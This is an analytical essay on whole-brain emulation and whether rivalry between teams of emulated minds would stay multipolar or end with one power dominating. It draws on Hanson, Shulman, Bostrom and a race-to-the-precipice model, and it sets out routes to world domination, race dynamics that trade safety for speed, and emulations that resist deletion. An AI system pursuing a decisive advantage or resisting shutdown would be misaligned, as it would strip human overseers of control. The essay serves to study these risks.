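# Competition between teams of emulated minds: many powers or one winner?

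## What are emulation teams, and how could one of them come to dominate?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a software model that would think and act as the person would. The running model is also called an emulation, though other writers call it an "upload", an "em" or, in some blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson, a "bot". Nobody has yet emulated a human. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what would follow if somebody did, because a skilled worker who exists as software could be copied a thousand times as soon as there was hardware to run the copies. Part of the argument is about whether rivalry between several companies or governments that had emulations at the same time would keep any one of them from ruling the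 rest, or would end with a single winner.

A project is a human organisation, private or national, that tries to build the first emulations. A team is a group of emulations that competes as a unit, together with whoever owns or backs them, such as a software firm's workforce or an army's planning staff. A template is the mind that a team copies, after it has been scanned and then trained for the work. A lineage, which Hanson calls a clan, is all the copies that descend from one scanned person.

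### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, divides the work into three capabilities, which are scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope, which destroys the original brain. The workshop's consensus was that a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be needed. Software then interprets the images by tracing each nerve cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the contacts through which cells signal to one another), sorting the cells into types and estimating how each one responds to its inputs. Finally, a large computer runs the resulting model moment by moment, with a simulated body and surroundings so that the mind has something to perceive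 and act on.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A brain with state x(t) at time t, input I and output O follows x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own internal state simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its rule for updating that state is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

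The definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so any two runs will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard behaves as the original person might have, and two copies started from the same state become two different continuations of that person.

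Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do by knowing the language the program is written in, without knowing how the program works. But emulation does require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail, coarser than individual atoms, below which the details don't affect what the brain does. Most workshop participants put that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells. If no such level exists, emulation may be infeasible.

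The roadmap also ranks levels of success, from an inventory of parts up to an emulation that is the same person as the original. The relevant level for economic and military competition is "social role-fit", where an emulation can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Consciousness is a separate, higher criterion. An emulation could still put a rival out of business without being conscious, if it worked, planned and bargained as its original would have.

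Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and finished maps of the female fruit fly's brain and the male fly's whole central nervous system. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre and contains some 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, but people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so even where the wiring is known, modellers lack the measurements they need to work out how the cells behave. Worm models reproduce a few simple behaviours, and whole-brain fly models predict some of the responses involved in feeding and grooming. As of early November 2026, no complete mouse connectome and no human emulation had been reported.

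Two announcements can make human brain emulation seem closer than it is. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have joined an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, and *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, in The Decoder, reported that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon built on a 2024 fly model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, only the layout of the connections and the number of contacts in that model came from the map of the fly's brain. A separate machine-learning model predicted the type of each synapse from microscope images, and the modellers gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Mineault (2026), reviewing a later wave of fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The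 second announcement was of a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed, and the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), in The Transmitter, describes a newer five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect.

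Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models at the level of cells' electrical activity are detailed enough. Schons now expects it "in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. These recent estimates are not independent, since Schons and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the 2025 report.

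### Copying, speed, saving and deletion

Every argument about competition between emulations depends on four things that owners could do with emulations but no employer or general can do with people.

A team could grow by copying its emulated minds. Hanson describes reading out the state of one emulated brain and writing it into a second while the first keeps running. The copy starts work with everything the original knew, so it needs no childhood or schooling. Ten rounds of doubling would turn one trained engineer into 1,024. Hardware, money and permission limit further copying.

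Teams could also run their emulations fast. In Hanson's worked example, an emulation thinks about 260 times faster than a human, with a body 7 millimetres tall to match and a brain that draws about 16 watts. More speed leaves less computing power for copies. A team that runs N copies at s times human speed gets N × s years of work out of each calendar year, and needs roughly N × s times the computing power that one emulation needs at human speed. Hardware that supports a thousand emulations at human speed might instead support ten at a hundred times that speed. The ten are more useful when each step of a task has to wait for the one before it, as in much research, while the thousand are better for work that divides easily.

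The same read-out lets a team save and restore minds. A team can store a mind once its training is complete, keep the file in several places, and restart it after an accident or an attack. It can also send the file over a communication line instead of sending anyone by air. Stored minds can also be stolen, and Hanson pointed out that pirates who steal a single copy of an emulation could make millions of illicit copies and hold them as slaves. If a team loses one file, a rival could acquire its best workers.

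Finally, whoever controls the hardware can stop a copy and erase it. An owner could start a copy for an afternoon's work and delete it that evening, or replace a copy that refused an order with a version saved before the refusal. Owners would have to prepare for resistance from emulations that regard deletion as death, though an emulation whose memories survive in another copy may accept it calmly.

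### A short history of the dispute

Hanson's March 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* opened the discussion of how emulations would affect wages, population and politics. The roadmap followed at the end of October 2008, according to the date on IEET's notice, *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008). Its workshop had deliberately left social and economic consequences aside. In November 2008, Carl Shulman took them up in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and Hanson in "Emulations Go Foom", both posted on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed. Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* came out in 2010, and Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* in 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) then covered the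 subject at greater length.

The people in this debate form a small circle. Hanson attended the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote the roadmap, each later wrote about the dangers. Nobody has observed an emulation, so all sides rely on economic theory, historical analogy and guesses about how copied people would behave.

### Three contests

Arguments about who would win often confuse contests with different players and prizes. One is the race between projects to produce the first working human emulation. Until a project succeeds, there are no human emulations to help, so the outcome depends on scanning, modelling, computing power and money.

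Once emulations exist, teams compete for customers and hardware, and this competition has no set end. They also compete under a government's laws. Even a firm that undercuts every rival depends on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to keep others out of its data centres.

States compete for control of territory and force, and no court can compel them to obey. A government that hasn't built emulations can still take part by buying them, stealing them or seizing the machines that run them on its own soil.

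Suppose that a laboratory in a small country runs the first emulation. Two years later, a foreign firm with better templates has taken most of its customers. A year after that, the large state where the firm keeps its computers nationalises the firm. The laboratory won the race to run an emulation, the firm won customers, and the state won control. We could learn little about the firm's success, and nothing about the state's, from an argument that the laboratory would have a long lead.

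### What counts as domination

Bostrom supplied two of the terms now usually used in this dispute. One is "singleton", which his 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The definition doesn't specify the kind of agency, so a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons.

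*Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [a project] to achieve complete world domination". A project could have such an advantage and decline to use it, or fail to notice it until rivals had caught up. The definition doesn't specify how large a lead must be in months or dollars. A six-month lead might be decisive if emulations multiplied a project's strength a hundredfold in that time, but trivial if they increased it by only a tenth.

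*Superintelligence* uses "multipolar outcome" for a society after the transition in which several superintelligent agencies compete. For emulations, it means a world in which several independent powers remain and none can impose its will on the rest. In a stable multipolar outcome, leads also tend to shrink, and no power gains by trying to overthrow the others. A world can be multipolar without being stable. Suppose there are three powers of equal size, one of which doubles every year while the other two double every two years. The world is clearly multipolar in the first year. After ten years, the fastest-growing power is 32 times the size of each of the others (2¹⁰ against 2⁵), and whatever kept the peace at the beginning may no longer do so.

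### Four routes to a single dominant party

One route to domination is a runaway lead. The first team uses its emulations to develop better emulations and hardware, widening its lead before anyone else enters the field. To dominate, it must improve faster than rivals can get its methods through leaks, purchase or theft, and then turn its technical lead into power over people who have armies.

A team could also come to dominate through the labour market, without a head start. Copies are cheap, so employers in every trade can hire the best worker available, and one lineage might come to fill most of the world's jobs. That would be dominance of a sort, but even with 90 per cent of the jobs, a lineage would not rule anyone if its copies had no common purpose. The claim therefore has two parts, that a single template would be best at a great many things and that its copies would act together.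 Either could be true without the other.

A team or state could come to dominate through war without any economic advantage. It might destroy its rivals' data centres or capture them intact, and the attacker might well be the side that expects to fall behind. To succeed, the attacker would have to defeat its rivals with a first strike before their saved copies start running elsewhere, and still have enough resources left to govern.

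Agreement is the only route in which no team wins. The powers set up a common authority, perhaps to limit copying or to prevent such a war, and give it the means to enforce its decisions. Under Bostrom's definition, this arrangement is a singleton even if every founding member keeps a vote. Agreement fails if the parties cannot check on one another, or if one of them expects to do better by waiting.

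Each of these is a separate claim, and a good objection to one may not affect the other three. Suppose, for illustration, that each route had a one in ten chance of succeeding and that the four were independent. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, so someone who doubted every route still could not dismiss the singleton. In reality the routes would not be independent. A team far ahead in the market has more hardware to fight with, so two of the routes would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. A treaty that prevents a war replaces one route with another, which raises that chance.

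## How close would the race to the first emulation be?

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) doubts that the project with the first working emulation could be much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. He bases this estimate on a story about investors, so it is only as good as the steps in that story.

### From the first investors to the first sale

An emulation that costs more to run than a human worker earns has little direct value. Hanson notes that this depends on speed, since an emulation that thinks ten times as fast as a person could cost ten times as much per hour and still break even. Exclusive rights to make an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from a trillion-dollar project with only a 1 per cent chance of success, but he doubts that anybody would fund one. Investors would keep only a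 small part of the gain, and people who control that much money hear so many crazy proposals that they would be unlikely to trust a sound one.

He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. They might expect their first emulations to be very expensive and hope to bring the cost down quickly. Few backers tolerate ten years of losses, so most projects would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

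That project's lead would depend on how many workable approaches exist. If there are many, each rival would have to retool before copying the winner. Hanson can't imagine that many, and he expects news of even a very expensive success to attract enormous investment. The one-year figure is therefore a judgement about how similar the projects would be.

The short lead in Hanson's story comes mostly from what rivals do after they hear of the first success. Suppose they can't copy the method, and 36 projects each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is about 5 per cent. So if at least one succeeds, the chance of a second success is only about one in six. Real projects would not be independent, because a better microscope or a published model of the synapse would help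 all of them and bring their finishing times closer together. Even so, the case for a one-year lead is a good deal weaker without copying.

The leading team would next have to make its emulation cheaper to run by testing simplifications one at a time and checking that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expects savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, because the first emulation would probably copy the brain in more detail than necessary. After that, he thinks, progress would come from many small improvements. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could make savings on that scale without understanding the software in detail, and that a project that understood it that well could also upgrade the minds themselves. If Yudkowsky is right, cutting costs would either take longer than Hanson expects or give the successful project much more than cheap labour.

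Sales of emulations would begin when running one cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would have to reorganise their work around it. The second project to build a working emulation could still be first to market if it handled regulators and suppliers better. A third might be first to reach the very low costs at which revenues are largest. Hanson cites as a precedent the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart, who saw that computer tools could be used to improve computer tools. Engelbart correctly foresaw what later tools would look like, but could not turn that insight into success for his own team.

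### Secrets before the first sale

In a comment on Hanson's post, Shulman thought that a project could stay ahead by keeping its work secret. Companies commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armed forces have kept them much longer when the people involved supported the organisation's aims. His example was the Manhattan Project, which leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism, while American counterintelligence had more success against the Nazis.

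Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that nobody keeps secrets. He attributes the enormous human lead over other animals to how little leaked to them. This is surely true, but it is consistent with leads of very different lengths between human projects. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, yet it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test of July 1945. A project can leak badly and still keep a lead of several years if its rivals have to build heavy industrial plant before they can use what they learn.

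The two also disagreed about who would work on the project. Hanson expected profit-seeking firms to choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, so their emulated staff would be no more loyal than ordinary employees. Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise such a firm, and that a state project would pick people for loyalty as well as skill.

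In his post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman (2008) also denied that earning money would give the secret away. He suggested that a project could sell what its emulations produce, such as music, books and computer games, through an existing company that doesn't mention where they came from. It might also privately ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers. The emulations would never leave the project's machines. This is a fair objection to Hanson's assumption that selling leads to leaks, since software companies already sell services while keeping their source code private.

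Secrecy hides a method better than it hides the news that the method works, and that news may be enough to attract funding for rivals. James Miller, an economist who joined the discussion, pointed out that a firm with an inferior design could raise all the capital it wanted if investors expected it to make a profit in the long run. Shulman agreed, provided that courts enforced contracts and the firm could approach lenders without a government seizing its technology.

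Little research on brain emulation is secret at present. Zanichelli and colleagues built their report on public data, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. In a field that small, a rival could acquire much of the know-how by hiring a handful of people. But researchers might stop publishing once somebody thought that trillions of dollars were at stake.

### Renting the first emulation

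Miller (2008), in *Billion Dollar Bots*, argues that the first emulation would appear years before anyone could afford to employ it. Better software can make up for weaker hardware, and vice versa, so a project with crude software could succeed early by renting a huge amount of computing power. In his example, a group with $300 million rents computing time at off-peak hours. If it needs only a thousand hours to prove its point, it can use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for that time. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

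Firms and rich individuals would do this at a loss, he thinks, for prestige and a place in history. Everyone would then expect falling hardware prices to make emulations cheap within their lifetimes, and governments would spend trillions on their own projects. Rivals would learn from the demonstration that the goal is reachable before the winner could profit from it, which makes a close race more likely.

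Miller's mechanism works only if computing power is what the first project lacks. Renting it doesn't help a project that has no brain scan to run or doesn't know how to turn a scan into a working model.

### Which technology comes last

A human emulation needs scanning, computing power and an understanding of how neurons behave. How close the race would be depends on which of these becomes available last.

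If computing power is the last technology needed, emulations arrive gradually and are easy to foresee. Laboratories already have the scans and the models, they can all follow the price of chips, and the first emulations are slow and expensive. Rivals are close behind because they are waiting for the same hardware. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, considers this the most gradual and predictable case, and his 2008 story of steadily falling costs fits it best.

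The other cases can lead to what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, calls a hardware overhang, where there is already enough computing power to run the software in vast numbers or at great speed when it first works. Shulman and Sandberg made this argument about machine intelligence in general in their 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. The longer the software is delayed while hardware improves, the more abrupt its effects are when it arrives. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years after the hardware was good enough, the same money buys 32 times as many copies as it would have at the start of the wait.

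If scanning is the bottleneck, outsiders could forecast the date of the first emulation fairly well by counting microscopes and estimating how fast each one works, but the economic effect would come suddenly once the scan was complete. Leads would depend mostly on money and starting dates. If a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years to scan, a project with 16,000 machines finishes in a year, and a rival that starts on the same day with 8,000 finishes a year later. A rival that first has to build its factory would be even further behind, and leaked software would not shorten that delay.

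Progress in understanding neurons is the hardest of the three to forecast. Scans might sit in storage for years until some group, perhaps a small one, found the rules that turn structure into behaviour. Every stored scan could then soon become an emulation. If the discovery fitted into a few pages of equations and leaked, anyone with a scan could follow in weeks. If the group kept it secret, rivals could spend heavily and still not know when they would find it. This case therefore allows both the closest race and the longest lead, and the dispute about secrecy matters most here.

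*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to a first emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. The plan could fail at scanning or at working out the rules, and nobody yet knows which is harder.

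### The cost of running one

A team might have enough computing power to run one emulation, but at too high a cost to replace a worker. Schons estimates that a human brain model would need one to three million gigabytes of memory. He regards memory as a tighter limit than calculating speed, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour.

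A 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives a similar range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalent chips and $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This is weak confirmation, because the post draws on the same 2025 report and its author used an AI model, Claude, for the rough calculations. The estimate also assumes that programmers have already achieved some of Hanson's easy gains. Simulated synapses need no computation until a signal reaches them, and the lower figures assume that the weakest synapses can be left out. Without the first of these savings, the author thinks an emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

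Running an emulation on these machines would cost 200 to 800 times as much as hiring an expert at $100 an hour. If the cost halved every year, the gap would close in about eight to ten years, and if it halved every two years, in about fifteen to nineteen. A rival two or three years behind could catch up long before the leader had anything worth selling. Speed would not preserve the leader's advantage either. The post's author thinks the machines could run an emulation at up to about five times human speed, but probably not at ten, because all the chips have to synchronise every tenth of a millisecond. Five times human speed is far below the 260 times in Hanson's worked example.

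At the same prices, a thousand hours of Miller's kind of demonstration would cost between $20 million and $80 million, far less than any estimate of the cost of scanning a human brain. A project that had a scan and a working model could easily raise the money to run it.

All this assumes that the emulation arrives at today's prices. Schons tentatively puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and thinks it could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years. If running costs halve every two years from 2026, they reach $100 an hour between about 2041 and 2045, before Schons's late-2040s date. If they halve every three years, they get there between about 2049 and 2055, after that date. Memory is the tighter limit, so its price matters more here than the price of calculation.

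In Hanson's scenario, rivals have time to catch up because emulation is unprofitable for a long period. That would happen only if emulation arrives while the hardware to run it is still too expensive. If it arrives on Schons's central date, it is a close call whether hardware will be cheap enough, and each year of delay in neuroscience makes it more likely that the first emulation will be cheap from the start. The leader could then sell emulations and use them itself right away.

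### How many projects could afford to enter

In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups compete if an attempt costs less than a billion dollars. Current estimates for emulating a human brain are well above that. Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, and says the true figure could easily be ten times higher. His simple extrapolation from the mouse, at today's equipment prices, gives about $100 billion for the first complete human wiring map alone. Later maps would cost less, at tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already exist.

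Zanichelli and colleagues compare the plant needed to a modern semiconductor factory, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel. The LessWrong post estimates that a one-year scan would take about 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1 billion to $2 billion, and adds that such machines don't yet exist at that scale. If that optimistic figure held for the whole programme, many large companies could afford to compete. At $100 billion, only a few governments and perhaps the richest technology firms could.

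In a crude model of entry, fewer projects compete when each one costs more. Suppose that each project costs F, that all have the same chance of winning, and that the prize is worth $100 billion after discounting for the chance that nobody succeeds. With n projects, each can expect $100 billion divided by n, so investors keep entering until n is about $100 billion divided by F. That means about a hundred projects if F is $1 billion, and about three if F is $30 billion. Governments might enter for reasons other than profit, but they also have reasons to share costs, which reduces the number of projects again.

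When fewer projects compete, the gaps between them are usually larger. If there are only three, the second may be far behind just because its funding came late. But large scientific programmes also have visible milestones, which can lead projects to start at about the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to set off massive investment in human-scale work. Several states might then start in the same year, using much the same published methods.

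There might also be only one project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* envisages a human emulation as the work of a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of CERN or the Human Genome Project. If such a coalition shared its results, all its members would have emulations on the same day and nobody would have a technical lead. But forming a consortium doesn't necessarily end a race. In 1998 the company Celera set out to beat the Human Genome Project, used its public data, and announced a draft genome jointly with it in June 2000.

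High fixed costs also give latecomers a reason to buy or steal a scan instead of making their own. A scan is a file, so a rival with a copy would need no microscopes.

### What a close race does to caution

Miller feared that the American and Chinese armed forces would fall into a prisoner's dilemma over emulations. Both would prefer that everyone slow down to make sure the new minds were friendly, but each would improve its own chance of winning by taking huge risks, whatever the other side did. He hoped for an American lead so large that China wouldn't try to compete and the United States could go slowly, but he doubted this would happen, given China's growth. Hanson thought there need not be a race to win, because emulation lowers costs, and firms and nations adopt such technologies for profit.

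Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model covers projects to build artificial intelligence and assumes that the first success would be transformative. Each of n projects has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The project with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a project down. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A project values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a project doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

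The equilibrium is easiest to see when every team knows every team's ability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it stays behind, its expected value is s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that gives its rival no reason to overtake, which is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. If e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.5 accepts a 50 per cent chance.

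More projects make the race closer, since the average gap between the best two of n projects is μ/(n + 1). The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum. In the column where nobody knows any project's ability, even their own, each project sets its safety at μ/(ne), up to a limit of 1.

| How much ability matters | Projects | Abilities unknown to all | Abilities known to all |
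|---|---|---|---|
| Little (μ = 1) | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Little (μ = 1) | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| A lot (μ = 4) | 2 | 0% | 23% |
| A lot (μ = 4) | 5 | 20% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk. With two projects, known abilities and μ at 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 67 to 42 per cent. Surprisingly, projects that know nothing about anyone's ability are the most careful, because none of them can see that a rival is close. The risk is higher when each project knows only its own ability, and whether full knowledge raises it further depends on e and μ. More competitors usually raise the risk, but if each project knows only its own ability and enmity is very low, a third can slightly reduce it by raising the likely ability of the winner.

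The result about information complicates Shulman's earlier recommendation of treaties backed by inspection as the way out of an arms race, because inspectors who report how far each side has got could make a close race more dangerous. However, the model doesn't include agreements, and inspectors could avoid much of the problem by verifying precautions without reporting progress. Emulation projects would probably know about each other's progress anyway, since a factory full of microscopes is hard to hide.

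The model's assumption that skimping on safety always helps a project to win carries over less well. Before the first emulation works, much caution is also good engineering. Scanning destroys the brain, so a project that skipped animal trials might discover afterwards that it had failed to record something essential, and would have lost its volunteer and perhaps a year. The model fits better once emulations run and projects compete to make them cheaper, because a project could then gain time by testing less thoroughly whether simplified minds stay sane, or by protecting its files less well.

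Another assumption of the model is that a disaster would be equally bad for everyone. But a deranged emulation that occupies 20,000 chips and thinks at human speed is mostly a danger to itself and its owners. The assumption is easier to accept if there is a large hardware overhang, because the same mistake could then be running in many thousands of copies before anyone noticed.

The value of e matters most, and Hanson and Shulman disagree about it. If second place is worth little, as Shulman feared, e is close to 1, and a leader with an advantage of 0.1 takes only a tenth of full precautions. If the runner-up can still sell emulations and grow rich, as Hanson expects, e might be 0.1, and a leader with the same advantage can take full precautions.

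## Could the first team turn a short lead into lasting control?

The value of coming second depends on what the leader can do before the second team succeeds. Hanson expected a gap of about a year, which is long enough for Shulman's case for a single winner. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argues that a team could use a short lead to multiply its research staff, who would then widen the lead.

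### Hiring copies instead of people

The argument starts when an emulation can first earn more than it costs to run. By then, Shulman supposes, a billion-dollar project has employed thousands of engineers of varying ability, some of whom know its design very well. The project can now copy one of its best engineers for less than it would pay to hire a stranger. If the copy lacks some skill, the project can run it at high speed while it studies the subject, then copy the trained version many times. Experts are no longer scarce, so only the supply of computing hardware limits research.

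Shulman describes this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of standard researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware that the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can support. The number of researchers at work is therefore h times e, and

ds/dt = h · e(s).

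More research makes emulations more efficient, so more researchers can work on the same machines.

As a rough example, if 5,000 engineers worked for ten years to produce the first cheap emulation, the total work s is 50,000 engineer-years. A hundred thousand emulated engineers would do that much work again in six months, and a million would do it in about 18 days.

Shulman thought that a government could run "many millions of copies" at once on its country's server farms, because each copy would cost less than a high-end wage. That number doesn't follow from the wage comparison alone. An emulation that costs $100 an hour costs $876,000 a year to run continuously, so a million of them would need hardware that rents for $876 billion a year. A government with hardware that rents for $100 billion a year could run about 114,000. That is still a far larger staff than the project had before, so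 Shulman's argument doesn't require millions of copies.

A more serious weakness is that the equation treats a thousand researchers working for a year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years. But some steps have to wait for others. A team must run a simplified mind for a while to find out whether it stays sane, and a factory needs months to make a new chip. If the staff is very large, growth would therefore be slower than the equation implies.

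### When a head start grows and when it fades

Shulman didn't say how efficiency depends on research. As an illustration, let e = a·s^k, where a and k are constants. Each doubling of s then multiplies efficiency by 2^k. If k is not 1, the solution is

s^(1−k) = s₀^(1−k) + (1−k)·a·h·t,

where s₀ is the stock of research at the start. If k is 1, then s = s₀·exp(a·h·t).

Suppose two teams have the same hardware and the second starts six months after the first. Each begins with one unit of research, and a·h is 1 per year. The table gives the leader's research as a multiple of the follower's.

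| Time since the leader started | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.49 | 1.65 | 3 |
| 11 months | 1.46 | 1.65 | 7 |
| 5 years | 1.16 | 1.65 | No value: the leader's research became infinite at 12 months |

When k is below 1, percentage growth slows and the head start matters less and less, so the ratio falls towards 1. When k is exactly 1, both teams grow exponentially and the ratio never changes. When k is above 1, the leader's research becomes infinite in a finite time. In the last column this happens after 12 months, when the follower's research has only doubled. In reality the leader would run into some limit that the equation leaves out, but it might be far ahead by then.

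If k is 1, growth doubles steadily at any value of h, and more hardware only shortens the doubling time, ln 2/(a·h). Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different function for each value of h. That is correct only if the doubling time is fixed in advance.

His point about hardware is sounder. In this equation, ten times the hardware produces the same history ten times as fast, whatever the relation between e and s. If a team acquires ten times its old hardware on the day it succeeds, it will do in the next 12 months what would have taken ten years with the old hardware.

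More hardware can also cancel a head start. In the k = 2 case, a follower that starts six months late with three times the leader's hardware reaches runaway growth after four months of its own work, two months before the leader would. If k is 1, any follower with more hardware eventually overtakes the leader. If k is 0.5, a follower with twice the leader's hardware ends up with about four times as much research as the leader.

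Leaks transfer knowledge but not hardware. If everything the leader learns reaches the follower after three months, the follower never falls more than three months behind in knowledge. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware can run only a tenth as many emulated researchers, even with a perfect copy of the leader's design.

### How long rapid improvement could last

Nobody knows k for emulations, and it probably wouldn't be constant. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out, and Bostrom expects much the same in *Superintelligence*. He calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent "recalcitrance", and thinks it would fall steeply when the first human emulation works and might rise again later.

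His reason is that making the first emulation requires an industrial scanning operation, while improving it is mostly a software problem. Programmers could experiment with adding neurons to parts of the cortex, or look for simpler models of the neuron. The team could scan people with other talents. Its managers would also have a lot to learn, since nobody has managed workers who can be copied and reset. After the team had made the easiest changes, each further gain would take more work. New scans would also soon add little, because a team can train copies of one template in different fields, and Bostrom thinks a single brain might be enough.

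So k might be above 1 for a while and then fall below it. The leader would have a burst of progress and then slow down, and its rivals would later have the same burst. Suppose the burst improves efficiency a thousandfold and the follower is a year behind. If the burst takes one month, the leader is then a thousand times as efficient as its rival for the next eleven months. If the same improvement comes at a steady rate over two years, the leader is never more than about 32 times as efficient. Either way the efficiency gap eventually closes, so the leader gains lasting control only if it uses its temporary advantage before then.

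*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists two reasons why the burst might be slow. Emulations might use so much computing power that little spare hardware was available for them, and they might be no cleverer than people, only faster and more numerous. But the guide calls it unclear whether emulations would bring a slower transition than AI.

### The same lead at different speeds

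With steady doubling and equal hardware, a lead is worth 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 15 years |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 10 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times | 10 months |

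Hanson and Shulman could agree that the leader would be a year ahead and still disagree about whether it could dominate. A year's lead is an ordinary commercial advantage if capability doubles every year or two, but it leaves the follower thousands of times weaker if capability doubles every month.

The 18-month row comes from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which he modifies a standard model of economic growth so that machines, including emulations, can do any work that people do. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years and general technology improves by 1 per cent a year. World output in the model doubles every 16 years without such machines, but every 18 months with them, because the supply of workers can grow as fast as employers want and labour becomes cheaper along with computers.

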